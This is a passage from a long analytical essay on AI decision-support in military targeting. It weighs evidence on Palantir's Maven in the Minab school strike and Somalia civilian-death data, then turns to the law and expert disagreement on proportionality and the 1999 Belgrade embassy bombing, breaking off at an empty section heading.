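Maven was in use across the campaign that day. The DIA's data contained the wrong label, regardless of how any program later used it. Almost everything else about the role of AI comes from anonymous officials or from inference.

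The early accounts mostly attributed the error to people rather than software. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and other programs, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, also blamed human analysts. They said the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab would have been on a list for years.

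Later accounts were less favourable. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. A French account of the same report, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, also lists excessive use of Maven as one of several contributing causes. Both headlines go further than their articles by presenting AI as the main cause.

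Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), but it has changed Maven. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the upgrades are meant to make Maven review its underlying intelligence again before it recommends anything. The upgrades suggest that Maven did not do this reliably before. They don't show that the missing check caused the strike, since Palantir would have good reason to add one after such an event regardless.

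The March and September accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "AI was to blame" can mean several things. It could mean that a vision model misclassified the school as a barracks, but no account describes this. It could mean that Maven took in the old DIA label and passed it on. Just Security raised this as a conjecture in the spring, and warned that the software might have made the outdated record seem more reliable than it was. Or it could mean that officers relied on the system to keep up a pace that left too little time for checking, which seems to be roughly what the September reports allege. Either of the last two is compatible with a human error in the record. The evidence so far strongly supports the outdated label and makes the role of haste plausible, but nobody outside the investigation can tell whether Maven recommended this building at all.

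The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. CNN's sources also said that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, when DIA analysts review all the imagery and intelligence on a strike. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace that stage. Senators and others then demanded the findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised the report "when the appropriate time is right". The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a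 month after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

### The people who used to check the lists

Some critics think the argument about AI distracts from a simpler cause. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls that the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, wrote a formal policy and hired about 166 people to carry it out. The plan included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk. Crootof writes that under Hegseth the Pentagon scrapped the policies, cut the posts and closed the new institutions.

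One of these institutions was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, who worked there from 2024, told the AP that the cuts stopped its updates to the no-strike lists. His account is the best evidence for Crootof's view, because that kind of work might have identified the school. Crootof also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. When troops mistake a civilian for a fighter, the estimate of civilian deaths leaves that person out, so somebody has to check the identification because a better formula makes no difference.

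But the cuts can't be the whole explanation. Bryant also said that the no-strike list was known to be out of date while he worked there. The school had been open for about a decade, through several administrations, and the analyst's note was lost years before Hegseth took office. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had wrongly identified it as a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. His account supports the general point about staffing, since Maven did not exist in 1999. It also suggests that armed forces neglect their databases even in ordinary times.

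The staff cuts seem to have removed one chance of catching the error, and the decision to override the warnings seems to have removed another. It is impossible to say whether either mattered more than Maven without knowing what Maven did. The cuts and the override would have been just as dangerous if planners had used paper maps, though the strikes would probably have hit fewer buildings on the first day.

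### Who was in the car at Barisha

Even a perfect register of buildings leaves out people on the move. Population figures give the likely number of people in a block of flats at noon, but they don't include a family walking past or a driver who turns into the street a minute before impact. Better sensors should help, but a 2019 strike in Syria shows how they can also make the estimate worse.

*Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), describes an American special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, home after a day's work at an olive press. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed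 both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand.

The account of Maven's role comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book, and that of the victims from Barakat's interview with the American broadcaster NPR. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, so its reasons for thinking the car was hostile are not public.

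If both accounts are right, the vision software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection didn't show who was inside or why they were there, which the commander needed to know. Without the software, the three men might have driven home unnoticed. Detection software protects civilians only if the people watching treat a new arrival as a possible bystander, and during a raid on the most wanted man in the world, they were more likely to see a threat.

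### Harm outside the circle

Planners look for victims only within the effect radius, usually within sight of the explosion, but many of the people a strike kills may be much further away. Geairon observes that in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, attacks on infrastructure have done the worst humanitarian harm through the long disruption that followed. A power cut stops water pumps and hospital equipment, a damaged telephone network delays ambulances, and a broken road keeps food from the market. The law requires planners to consider such indirect harm when they can foresee it.

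Geairon's main example is an electrical substation that supplies both a military site and a city. Like the convoy's empty road, a substation with nobody in it adds nothing to the standard estimate of deaths. In the past, planners knew that a blackout would probably hurt people but could say little about how long it would last or whom it would affect. A model of the power grid can simulate the failure, estimate how long it will last, and show which districts, pumping stations and hospitals would lose power. Electricity companies and disaster agencies already use such models.

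The results are sensitive to details that are hard to find out in a war. Suppose a hospital has generator fuel for three days. If engineers can repair the substation in two days, the model predicts no deaths there. If the repair takes ten days, the hospital has no power for a week. The estimate therefore depends on things that aren't visible from a drone: whether spare transformers exist, whether the engineers have fled and whether anyone will shoot at them while they work.

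Geairon warns that a simulation can create an illusion of precision. Wartime data often leave out improvised repairs, alternative networks and the informal routes by which aid arrives. A model that doesn't include such a route will show no harm when a strike cuts it. The planner may then leave out a serious consequence without having decided that it didn't matter. Some losses are hard to count. When a strike near a school closes it for a year, children lose their education and the neighbourhood may lose a shelter and a meeting place, but these losses don't appear in a table of expected deaths.

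Still, software probably has the most to add here, because nobody can trace a failure through a city's power and water networks in their head the way they can recognise a school in a photograph. Geairon thinks such tools could make planners more diligent, provided they can inspect and challenge the results. Better models would also make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

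### The case that software protects civilians

The most systematic version of the optimistic case is now almost five years old. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on several thousand real incidents of civilian harm to work out how such harm happens, then asked which causes AI could address. Both worked at CNA, an American research organisation. They recommended starting with four functions:

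- an alert when additional people appear around the target, since troops concentrating on the target may miss them
- a comparison between the images behind the collateral damage estimate and the latest ones, to pick up changes such as extra cars beside a building
- a warning that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one that observers were following earlier
- recognition of protective symbols such as the red cross, which the Australian armed forces had already tried in field experiments

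All four functions check a decision that people are already making, and none requires the software to decide what a life is worth. Lewis and Ilachinski also examined a drone strike in Kabul and found that several of the functions might have helped to avert it. But they wrote that no technology would remove the risk to civilians, and that they saw no military trying to acquire tools for the purpose of reducing it.

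Image comparison is the function closest to what was needed at Minab, but it would have worked only if the planners' images dated from before the conversion. If they were using a photograph from 2025, the school would have been in both pictures and the software would have found no change. The planners needed to compare a recent picture with the label in the database. Albergotti argues that AI could easily have done this, since the walls and entrance were visible from above and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. A Collateral Concern Check connected to such listings might have found it too.

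This is a strong argument for using more software, at least for checking. Its weakness is that the databases already contained warnings, and commanders went ahead. Another alert would have helped only if someone had been required to stop and deal with it. A system could enforce that by blocking any target whose record is older than a set limit, but a commander in a hurry would presumably want a way to override the block.

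David Deptula, a retired American general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, also welcomes these tools, partly for a different reason. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 it could take over 45 days to get a target in Syria approved, because the rules for some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Faster vetting would let commanders strike sooner with the same assurance. But Deptula doubts that the tools would help against a major power such as China, where there could be thousands of targets a day and the most important would be in deep bunkers away from civilians. Minab is a partial counterexample, because it was one of about a thousand targets on the first day of a war between states and there were children next to it.

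### Somalia before and after Maven

TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Palantir had made civilian protection part of how it sells its software. On the day that article was published, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of Maven's first years in Somalia, which found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm.

The method is a simple comparison. Airwars keeps a record of alleged American strikes in Somalia going back to 2007. Manson's book dates the arrival of Maven's computer vision there to December 2017, so Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

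| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the 54 extra deaths. Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 before Maven to 0.52 after. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, roughly 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19. The change in the last row could easily be chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

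The comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from that of other changes at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Officers further down the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. In the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) acknowledges the other factors and concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is close to impossible.

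The figures are evidence against the simple optimistic view that better detection reduces civilian deaths more or less by itself, though they don't show that Maven killed anyone. If Maven made each strike safer in Somalia, something else more than offset the gain. Finding more targets faster was one of Maven's purposes, so the software may have caused some of the additional strikes. A technology can make each strike safer and still increase total deaths if it makes strikes much easier to carry out. In reply to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen, but Bot Mutiny's summary includes no figures from the company.

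These were also early models. According to Manson, the first generation detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent, though it isn't clear that this applied in Somalia, where the developers had collected much of their training footage. A study of the current Maven might have different results.

Such a study would need a list of which strikes used AI, and the American military may not have one. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A Central Command official said that Maven had helped to find targets for that night's strikes, which hit more than 85 sites. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when Airwars asked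 whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first answered that there was no indication that it had, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described.

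## Weighing military gain against civilian deaths

Even if the estimate of civilian deaths is right, someone still has to decide whether the target is worth that many deaths. The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" harm, but the treaty that contains it, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, doesn't define the word or give any figures. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* calls the rule a "singularly subjective and indeterminate legal standard".

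### Two quantities without a common unit

Whether officers would call a strike that would probably kill six civilians excessive depends on the target. Few would if it were a rocket launcher about to fire at a crowded town, but nearly all would if it were a lorry full of spare boots. A target's value can also change within hours. A bridge matters a great deal if an enemy tank column will reach it at dusk, but very little once the column has crossed.

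To calculate whether six deaths were excessive, a planner would have to express the deaths and the military gain in the same unit, and no such unit exists. Military gain may consist of weapons destroyed, ground taken or days saved. Harm to civilians includes deaths, injuries and damaged property, and *Collateral Kids* (2024) examines whether the law requires commanders to weigh a child's death more heavily than an adult's. It is also unclear how much the safety of the attacker's own soldiers should count towards the military gain. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War’s Multiple Levels*, find that international law gives no clear answer on how far a state may go to protect its soldiers when doing so kills more civilians. The law therefore did not tell the convoy's planner how much weight to give to soldiers or to civilians.

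Lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty allows commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement and relies on their common sense and good faith. Two reasonable commanders can therefore disagree about a strike and both act lawfully. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) explains that investigators may consider only what the commander could have known when deciding. The death toll therefore doesn't settle whether a strike was lawful, since a careful strike may kill fifty people and a reckless one may, by luck, kill nobody.

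Criminal courts give commanders even more leeway. According to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE, the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes an attack a crime only if the civilian harm is "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage.

Attackers weigh military gain against civilian deaths late in the legal analysis. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Chatham House Report on Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the proportionality rule covers only incidental harm, meaning harm that occurs during an attack on a military objective. The attacker must also take precautions first. If waiting an hour would spare three people without reducing the military gain, the attacker has to wait, however valuable the target is.

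### The case against numbers

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support software may reduce this judgement to arithmetic. A commander who sees a casualty estimate, a risk score and a ranked list of targets might only compare the figures. The software could then appear to justify a strike that the law forbids. Dorsey accepts that these systems can also help prevent violations, but worries that they extend an older habit of translating legal and moral questions into thresholds and statistics, faster and on a larger scale.

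The habit of measuring war in numbers goes back at least to the Vietnam War, when American officials used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Many of the inputs were subjective, and people manipulated some of them, so the scores were a poor guide to conditions in the villages. The underlying mistake was to treat whatever one can't measure as unimportant. Critics named it the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for much of the war. In the following decades, American planners developed formal estimates of collateral damage, which concentrated on infrastructure at first and on civilian deaths later.

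Dorsey's example of this habit is the non-combatant cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike must go to a higher authority. American forces reportedly used a value of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and they have sometimes set it as low as zero. A commander whose cutoff is 30 may come to regard 29 deaths as routine and look less hard for a way to avoid them, even though the value was never meant to determine whether a strike is lawful. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. The Pentagon had dropped cutoff values from its doctrine by 2018.

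This history doesn't prove that numbers make commanders judge worse. The village scores failed partly because the data were bad, which is as much a reason to collect better data as to stop measuring. With a cutoff of zero, every strike expected to kill a civilian goes to a senior officer, which probably protects people. We also don't know how commanders would have judged the same strikes without figures. Still, Vietnam is a warning that an army can mistake a convenient score for its actual goal, and this warning is relevant to the new software because it produces so many scores.

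Other lawyers worry about how software affects a commander's reasoning even when the commander stays in charge. Some software might offer a verdict, such as "this attack would be proportionate", based on patterns in earlier cases, but the commander has to judge this attack and the gain it offers today. Software that only supplies information can also cause problems, because it has to decide who is a civilian before it can count civilians. Suppose it labels men of a certain age who carry guns as fighters, although in some places farmers carry guns too. The commander then weighs the military gain against a civilian total that already depends on a legal decision, and usually can't see how the program made that decision.

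Anna Greipl gives another example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). A system that identifies threats by how people walk may flag a disabled civilian, because its training data included nobody who moved like that. Officers are unlikely to notice the error if it fits what they already expect.

Greipl also finds a weakness in the usual defence of human judgement. Many lawyers assume an ideal decision-maker who is rational, neutral and free of emotion, but a software company can claim that its product meets that standard better than any officer does. Greipl would rather give up the ideal and accept that people and software influence each other from the design stage onwards.

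Human staffs also influence commanders. Intelligence officers have always chosen which reports to pass on and whom to describe as a fighter. But a commander can ask an officer to explain that choice. Ten officers are also unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, while a single program can repeat its mistake across thousands of targets.

### The case for stating the rate

DeWees and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion from Dorsey. They argue that any choice about an attack places a value on both lives and a military objective, even if nobody writes those values down. If so, a commander who refuses to state how many lives an objective is worth still makes that judgement, and nobody else can examine it.

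Examining a commander's decisions could reveal how much the commander values one target relative to another. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a headquarters that will probably kill 20 civilians, and in the same week refuses a strike on an air base that would probably kill 5. Let *k* be the least military value the commander demands for each expected death. The approval implies that the headquarters is worth at least 20*k*, and the refusal implies that the air base is worth less than 5*k*, so the commander must value the headquarters at more than four times the air base.

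Suppose the commander has told the staff that the air base is half as important as the headquarters. By that ranking, the base is worth at least 10*k*, and the commander should have approved the second strike too. Either the ranking is wrong, or one of the decisions is, or the strikes differ in some way not reflected in the figures. This mismatch would be hard to notice without the numbers.

People outside the operations room could also challenge a stated rate. A minister might find it too high, or an inquiry might ask why it doubled in March. A judgement that civilian deaths were not "excessive" is much harder to challenge, because an army can say after almost any strike that it made that judgement in good faith.

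As with the convoy's weight, it helps to state the expected harm in words. DeWees and colleagues imagine a commander who acknowledges that someone has a 12 per cent chance of dying on a mission and judges the target to be worth the risk. A similar statement about bystanders would be harder to write: "I expect this strike to kill 14 people who have done nothing wrong, and I judge the target to be worth it."

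The best answer to this argument is that a decision can imply a rate of exchange between military gain and civilian deaths without showing that the same rate should apply next time. Someone who spends a Saturday helping a friend move house, but wouldn't help a stranger for £100, hasn't made a mistake about what Saturdays are worth. The calculation above assumes that *k* stays the same from one strike to the next, but there may be good reasons for it to change. For example, the civilians beside the air base might be refugees whom the army had told to shelter there.

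Staff may also come to treat a stated rate as an allowance. If it permits 20 deaths, staff in a hurry may stop looking for a plan that would kill only 5, although the duty to take precautions requires them to keep looking. A rate is therefore safer for checking whether a commander's decisions are consistent than for authorizing the next strike.

### How far experts agree

All these arguments assume that trained people can weigh lives against military gain, with or without numbers. Researchers can't mark answers as right or wrong, because nobody knows how many civilian deaths a given military gain justifies. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), published in the *European Journal of International Law*, reports an experiment that looked for three signs of reliability: experts should broadly agree with one another, respond to the value of the target, and not be swayed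 by irrelevant details. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) had already presented detailed results in Hebrew.

The participants included 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The officers had served an average of 17 years, and about 62 per cent had combat experience.

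Everyone read two scenarios in random order. In both, country B has invaded country A without justification, and the war is two weeks old. In one, A has a chance to destroy B's main headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value. In the other, the target is a fairly small air base, one of three that B uses. Both targets are next to densely populated areas, A has no way to get the same result with less harm, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow.

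Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could then say that A may attack only if no civilians would die, that it may attack almost regardless of how many civilians would die, or that it may attack if no more than a certain number would die, which they had to specify. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

The academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, while the public split fairly evenly between all three positions. The experts also tended to accept more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule implies they should, and the public did not do so reliably. So the experts seemed to understand the principle. When they had to name a number, however, they disagreed widely:

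| Group | Number who gave a figure for the headquarters | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 66 | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 99 | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Public | 196 | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

A quarter of these officers would allow no more than about 30 deaths to destroy the headquarters, and another quarter would allow 200 or more. Some answers were so high that the officers' mean was 11,448. Their median was 50 for both targets, so their sensitivity to the target's value appears mainly in comparisons of each officer's own two answers. Fewer than a quarter of the academics and fewer than half of the officers gave a number for the headquarters.

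Differences in training don't seem to explain the spread. Lawyers and philosophers gave similar answers, and so did officers with and without combat experience. Nationality mattered much more. Among American officers, the middle half of the answers for the headquarters covered a range 5.4 times the median. For academics from other countries, the group that agreed most, the range was 1.15 times the median.

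American officers also tended to accept more civilian deaths than Israeli officers, a difference that the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* emphasises. Statman and colleagues think the higher numbers may partly explain the wider disagreement, because people become less sensitive to differences as quantities grow. Going from 400 deaths to 410 feels like a smaller change than going from 10 to 20. Even so, officers in the two armies had learned the same rule and applied it differently.

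The experiment also bears on Dorsey's worry about numbers. Some participants read that the attack would kill about 30 civilians. Statman and colleagues report that this figure influenced the academics and the public but not the officers. That would be reassuring, because officers approve strikes, but the appendix shows that the effect on the first two groups is not statistically significant, and there were too few officers to rule out a moderate effect on them. A better test would compare what officers approve when they see the same strike with different software estimates and with no estimate.

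### Unreliable judgement, or no single answer

The experiment can't show whether disagreement about proportionality means that some answers are wrong or that several are defensible. If five thermometers in one room show five temperatures, at least four are wrong, but if five people disagree about how much of their income they should give to charity, all five answers may be defensible.

The scenarios don't specify how much the headquarters is worth. Participants learned that nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the war or the number of lives lost. One officer may have imagined a week of enemy confusion, and another the end of the invasion. They could accept very different numbers of civilian deaths and still agree about how much a civilian's life should count. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that nobody could say by what coefficient to multiply an unspecified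 military value to get the permitted number of deaths. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what the attack would achieve, and better information could reduce that part.

Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who replied to the Hebrew report by Statman and colleagues, suggests measuring military gain in lives too. If planners think that destroying the headquarters would save 300 lives by shortening the war, they can compare those lives with the 50 civilians the strike would kill. Kremnitzer concedes that such estimates are difficult. But they would show whether two officers disagree about the course of the war or about what it is right to do.

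Kremnitzer also proposes that officers imagine the roles reversed and ask how many of their own civilians they would accept the enemy killing for a similar military gain. This might expose a double standard, but it wouldn't produce agreement, because officers could disagree just as much about the reversed case.

Some evidence suggests that people's politics affect these judgements. In an earlier experiment on the targeted killing of suspected terrorists, 331 lawyers and legal academics responded to the relevant facts, as they should, but their verdicts also correlated strongly with their ideology. One could call this bias, or one could argue that people with different values will inevitably weigh lives differently and that nobody has shown which values are correct.

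Emotion is easier to classify as a source of error. Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen, who warn that gut instinct can bypass the whole deliberation. Questioning the same officers again a month later would be a simple way to measure this kind of unreliability. An officer who said 50 the first time and 400 the second would be guessing, whatever the right answer is.

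Whatever the reason for the officers' disagreement, the safety of someone who lives next to the headquarters depends on which officer is on duty. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up by members of the research team, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching the problem through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character. That may be a sensible way to choose and train commanders, but it gives a legal adviser little to check before a particular strike.

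Amichai Cohen makes a more practical proposal in another reply to the experiment. Cohen describes a view that the treaty's drafters kept "excessive" vague on purpose, and that civilians get most of their protection from the duties to take precautions, warn them where possible and investigate afterwards. International courts have convicted a few people over disproportionate attacks, but in each case the attackers had also neglected precautions. According to Cohen, no court has convicted anyone solely because too many people died.

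Statman and colleagues partly agree. They point out that experts reach similar judgements in extreme cases, and that the drafters may have had only those cases in mind. In doubtful cases, they suggest, states should perhaps hold back unless their existence is at stake. They acknowledge that restraint can also have a moral downside, since an enemy that escapes attack may kill civilians elsewhere.

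Cohen's emphasis on precautions seems right, because they are much easier to verify. Either someone checked the target list against a recent photograph or no one did, but there may be no definite answer to whether 50 deaths were excessive. Armies still need to weigh military gain against civilian deaths, though, because some strikes will kill civilians even after an army has taken every feasible precaution.

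The experts in the experiment contributed something a casualty estimate lacks, because they understood that acceptable harm depends on the target, and most of them rejected both extremes. Beyond that, the judgement depends heavily on who makes it. Requiring an officer to approve every strike doesn't settle how much civilian harm an army will accept, because one officer may stop at 30 deaths and another at 200. Kremnitzer recommends mock trials in which lawyers and experienced commanders would argue over different situations and build up a body of rulings. Officers could then at least learn how much they disagree before they have to decide on a real strike.

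## Judging diplomatic and political consequences

A strike can be lawful and proportionate and still be a mistake because of how other governments respond. Under British targeting doctrine, a policy adviser handles this problem by answering "should we?", while a separate legal adviser answers whether the force could strike in compliance with international law, as Summers explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026). *Lawful but Awful*, a report on British military operations abroad, warns that complying with the law is not the same as having a good strategy.

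### What political judgement covers

Summers describes several ways a lawful strike can backfire. It can anger a third party whose support a peace settlement will need, split a coalition, or lead local people to stop supplying the force with intelligence. The enemy's reaction matters too. A government that loses a radar station may do nothing, or it may fire on a neighbouring country's oil terminals.

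A policy adviser also has to ask whether the strike serves the purpose of the war. Bombing a power station may make sense to an army that wants a surrender within days, but much less sense to one that expects to be helping a new government run the same city's hospitals a month later. The adviser has to consider precedent too. If one navy boards a foreign merchant ship based on secret intelligence, other navies can cite that when they want to do the same.

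Diplomatic and political consequences depend on choices that other people haven't made yet, unlike most of what goes into a collateral damage estimate, such as the physics of a bomb's blast. An offended ally, for example, may close its airbases, complain in private, or decide that it needs the alliance too much to do either.

### Why the reactions are hard to predict

Serious diplomatic ruptures are rare, so there is little data for training a statistical model to predict them. Suppose that 1 per cent of strikes near a neutral country's property cause a rupture. A program that always predicts "no rupture" will be right 99 per cent of the time, but it is useless because it misses every rupture. It also takes many cases to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk. If the true rate were 3 per cent, 100 strikes would still produce one rupture or none about a fifth of the time. The difference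 matters greatly to a commander if a rupture could lead to war, but the commander is unlikely to have 100 comparable strikes to study.

Past cases can also become a poor guide when people's behaviour changes. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes how models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The outbreak of a war probably changes habits at least as much. The paper also warns against assessing social movements across the Middle East with software that reads public mood in only one dialect of Arabic.

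Opponents also adapt, which is one reason Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt machine prediction in war. A government that learns its rival expects it to back down has a new reason to stand firm.

The right target also depends on what a government wants. In an essay for CSIS, the strategic studies scholar James Johnson lists questions that machines handle badly, such as when a state should sue for peace and what to do if its allies see things differently. Ministers disagree about such questions and change their minds. If the cabinet abandons the aims of a March directive in May, software may still be ranking targets by those aims.

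People are poor at predicting politics too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they barely beat random guessing and did worse than simple statistical rules. So the case for human political judgement can't rest on foresight alone. The stronger arguments are that ministers can decide what the government wants, which isn't a matter of prediction, and that a diplomat can ask the neutral state how it would react, or win its consent beforehand and so change the reaction the software is meant to predict.

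### Lists and referrals

Armed forces reserve some of these judgements for people more senior than the operator at the screen. The main American targeting manual, Joint Publication 3-60, supplements the no-strike list with a restricted target list. This list covers valid military targets that a force may attack only under certain conditions, such as using a particular weapon or consulting another headquarters first. If an attack could have grave political consequences, the target goes through sensitive target approval and review, which can take it up to the defence secretary or the president. That leader can then weigh the expected military gain against the political risk and approve or refuse the attack.

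British ministers can delegate approval of attacks to a commander and reserve some decisions for themselves. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, officials drafted a delegation to Air Marshal Brian Burridge, the British commander. It would have let him approve an attack on any of three key individuals, wherever they were, without asking ministers and with no limit on civilian casualties. Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, had "no doubt" that Burridge would consider proportionality carefully, but suggested that the government think about giving guidance on how to assess it. Delegating approval is itself a political decision, which ministers make before anyone knows where the target will be at the time of the attack.

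In a coalition, more people can say no to a strike. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, allied governments could object to individual targets, and French objections kept some of Belgrade's bridges standing.

AI doesn't seem to have changed these rules much. A senior policymaker quoted in UK Defence Journal called modern targeting policy "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a 2026 paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds that the organisational, procedural and human aspects of targeting have received far less attention than they need, given how much digital systems change the work.

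Referring decisions upward is slow, as David Deptula's complaint about 45-day approvals in Syria illustrates, and it can pull senior people into small decisions. Johnson calls the extreme case the "tactical general", a senior officer who has live battlefield data and can't resist running the fight from afar. Junior officers then get less practice, and may struggle if the enemy cuts their communications.

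No head of government could seriously examine 340 targets a day, so most of the protection comes from the rule for choosing which ones to refer. Software can apply such a rule to a thousand records in seconds, and would probably miss fewer than a tired staff officer. But a rule for referring every embassy to the president works only if the building is recorded as an embassy.

### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The planners thought they were attacking the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, the Yugoslav arms agency mentioned earlier. CIA officers had begun considering the agency as a target that March. They had a street address for its headquarters, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates for a guided bomb. An officer estimated the building's position from maps, using the pattern of house numbers on nearby streets. This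 method is reasonable for finding a house on foot but far too imprecise for aiming a bomb. The agency was about 300 metres from the estimated position.

The usual check for protected buildings failed to expose the mistake because the embassy had moved in 1996 and the military's databases still placed it at its old address across the river.

The United States sent Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, to explain the embassy bombing to the Chinese government on 17 June. The State Department published his presentation in July (Pickering, 1999, *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). According to Pickering, no stage of the target review caught the wrong location or the outdated databases, and nobody consulted anyone who might have recognised the building. One intelligence officer suspected it was the wrong building and told colleagues and military contacts, but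 nobody stopped the attack.

The CIA was new to nominating targets. The Independent reported that the arms agency was the only target the CIA nominated during the war, and that up-to-date maps later turned up at the CIA. Tenet (1999), in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, told Congress that CIA officers had no procedural guidelines for targeting, so no process ensured that they used everything the agency knew. He said the workforce was stretched, but refused to offer limited resources or time pressure as an excuse.

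The Independent called the bombing of the Chinese embassy the most diplomatically costly mistake of the war. Crowds in Beijing threw stones at the American embassy. China suspended military contacts and human rights talks, and did not accept that the bombing was an accident. The United States eventually agreed to pay $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, Hamre (1999) promised Congress on behalf of the Pentagon that targeting procedures would change.

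The people who approved the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade thought the target was an arms agency. As at Minab, they were wrong about what the building was, and nobody misjudged how China would react to an attack on its embassy. Sending the file to a more senior person would have made little difference, since even a president would have read the same description of the target. Sending it to someone with different knowledge, such as a diplomat who had served in Belgrade since 1996, might have prevented the attack.

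### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

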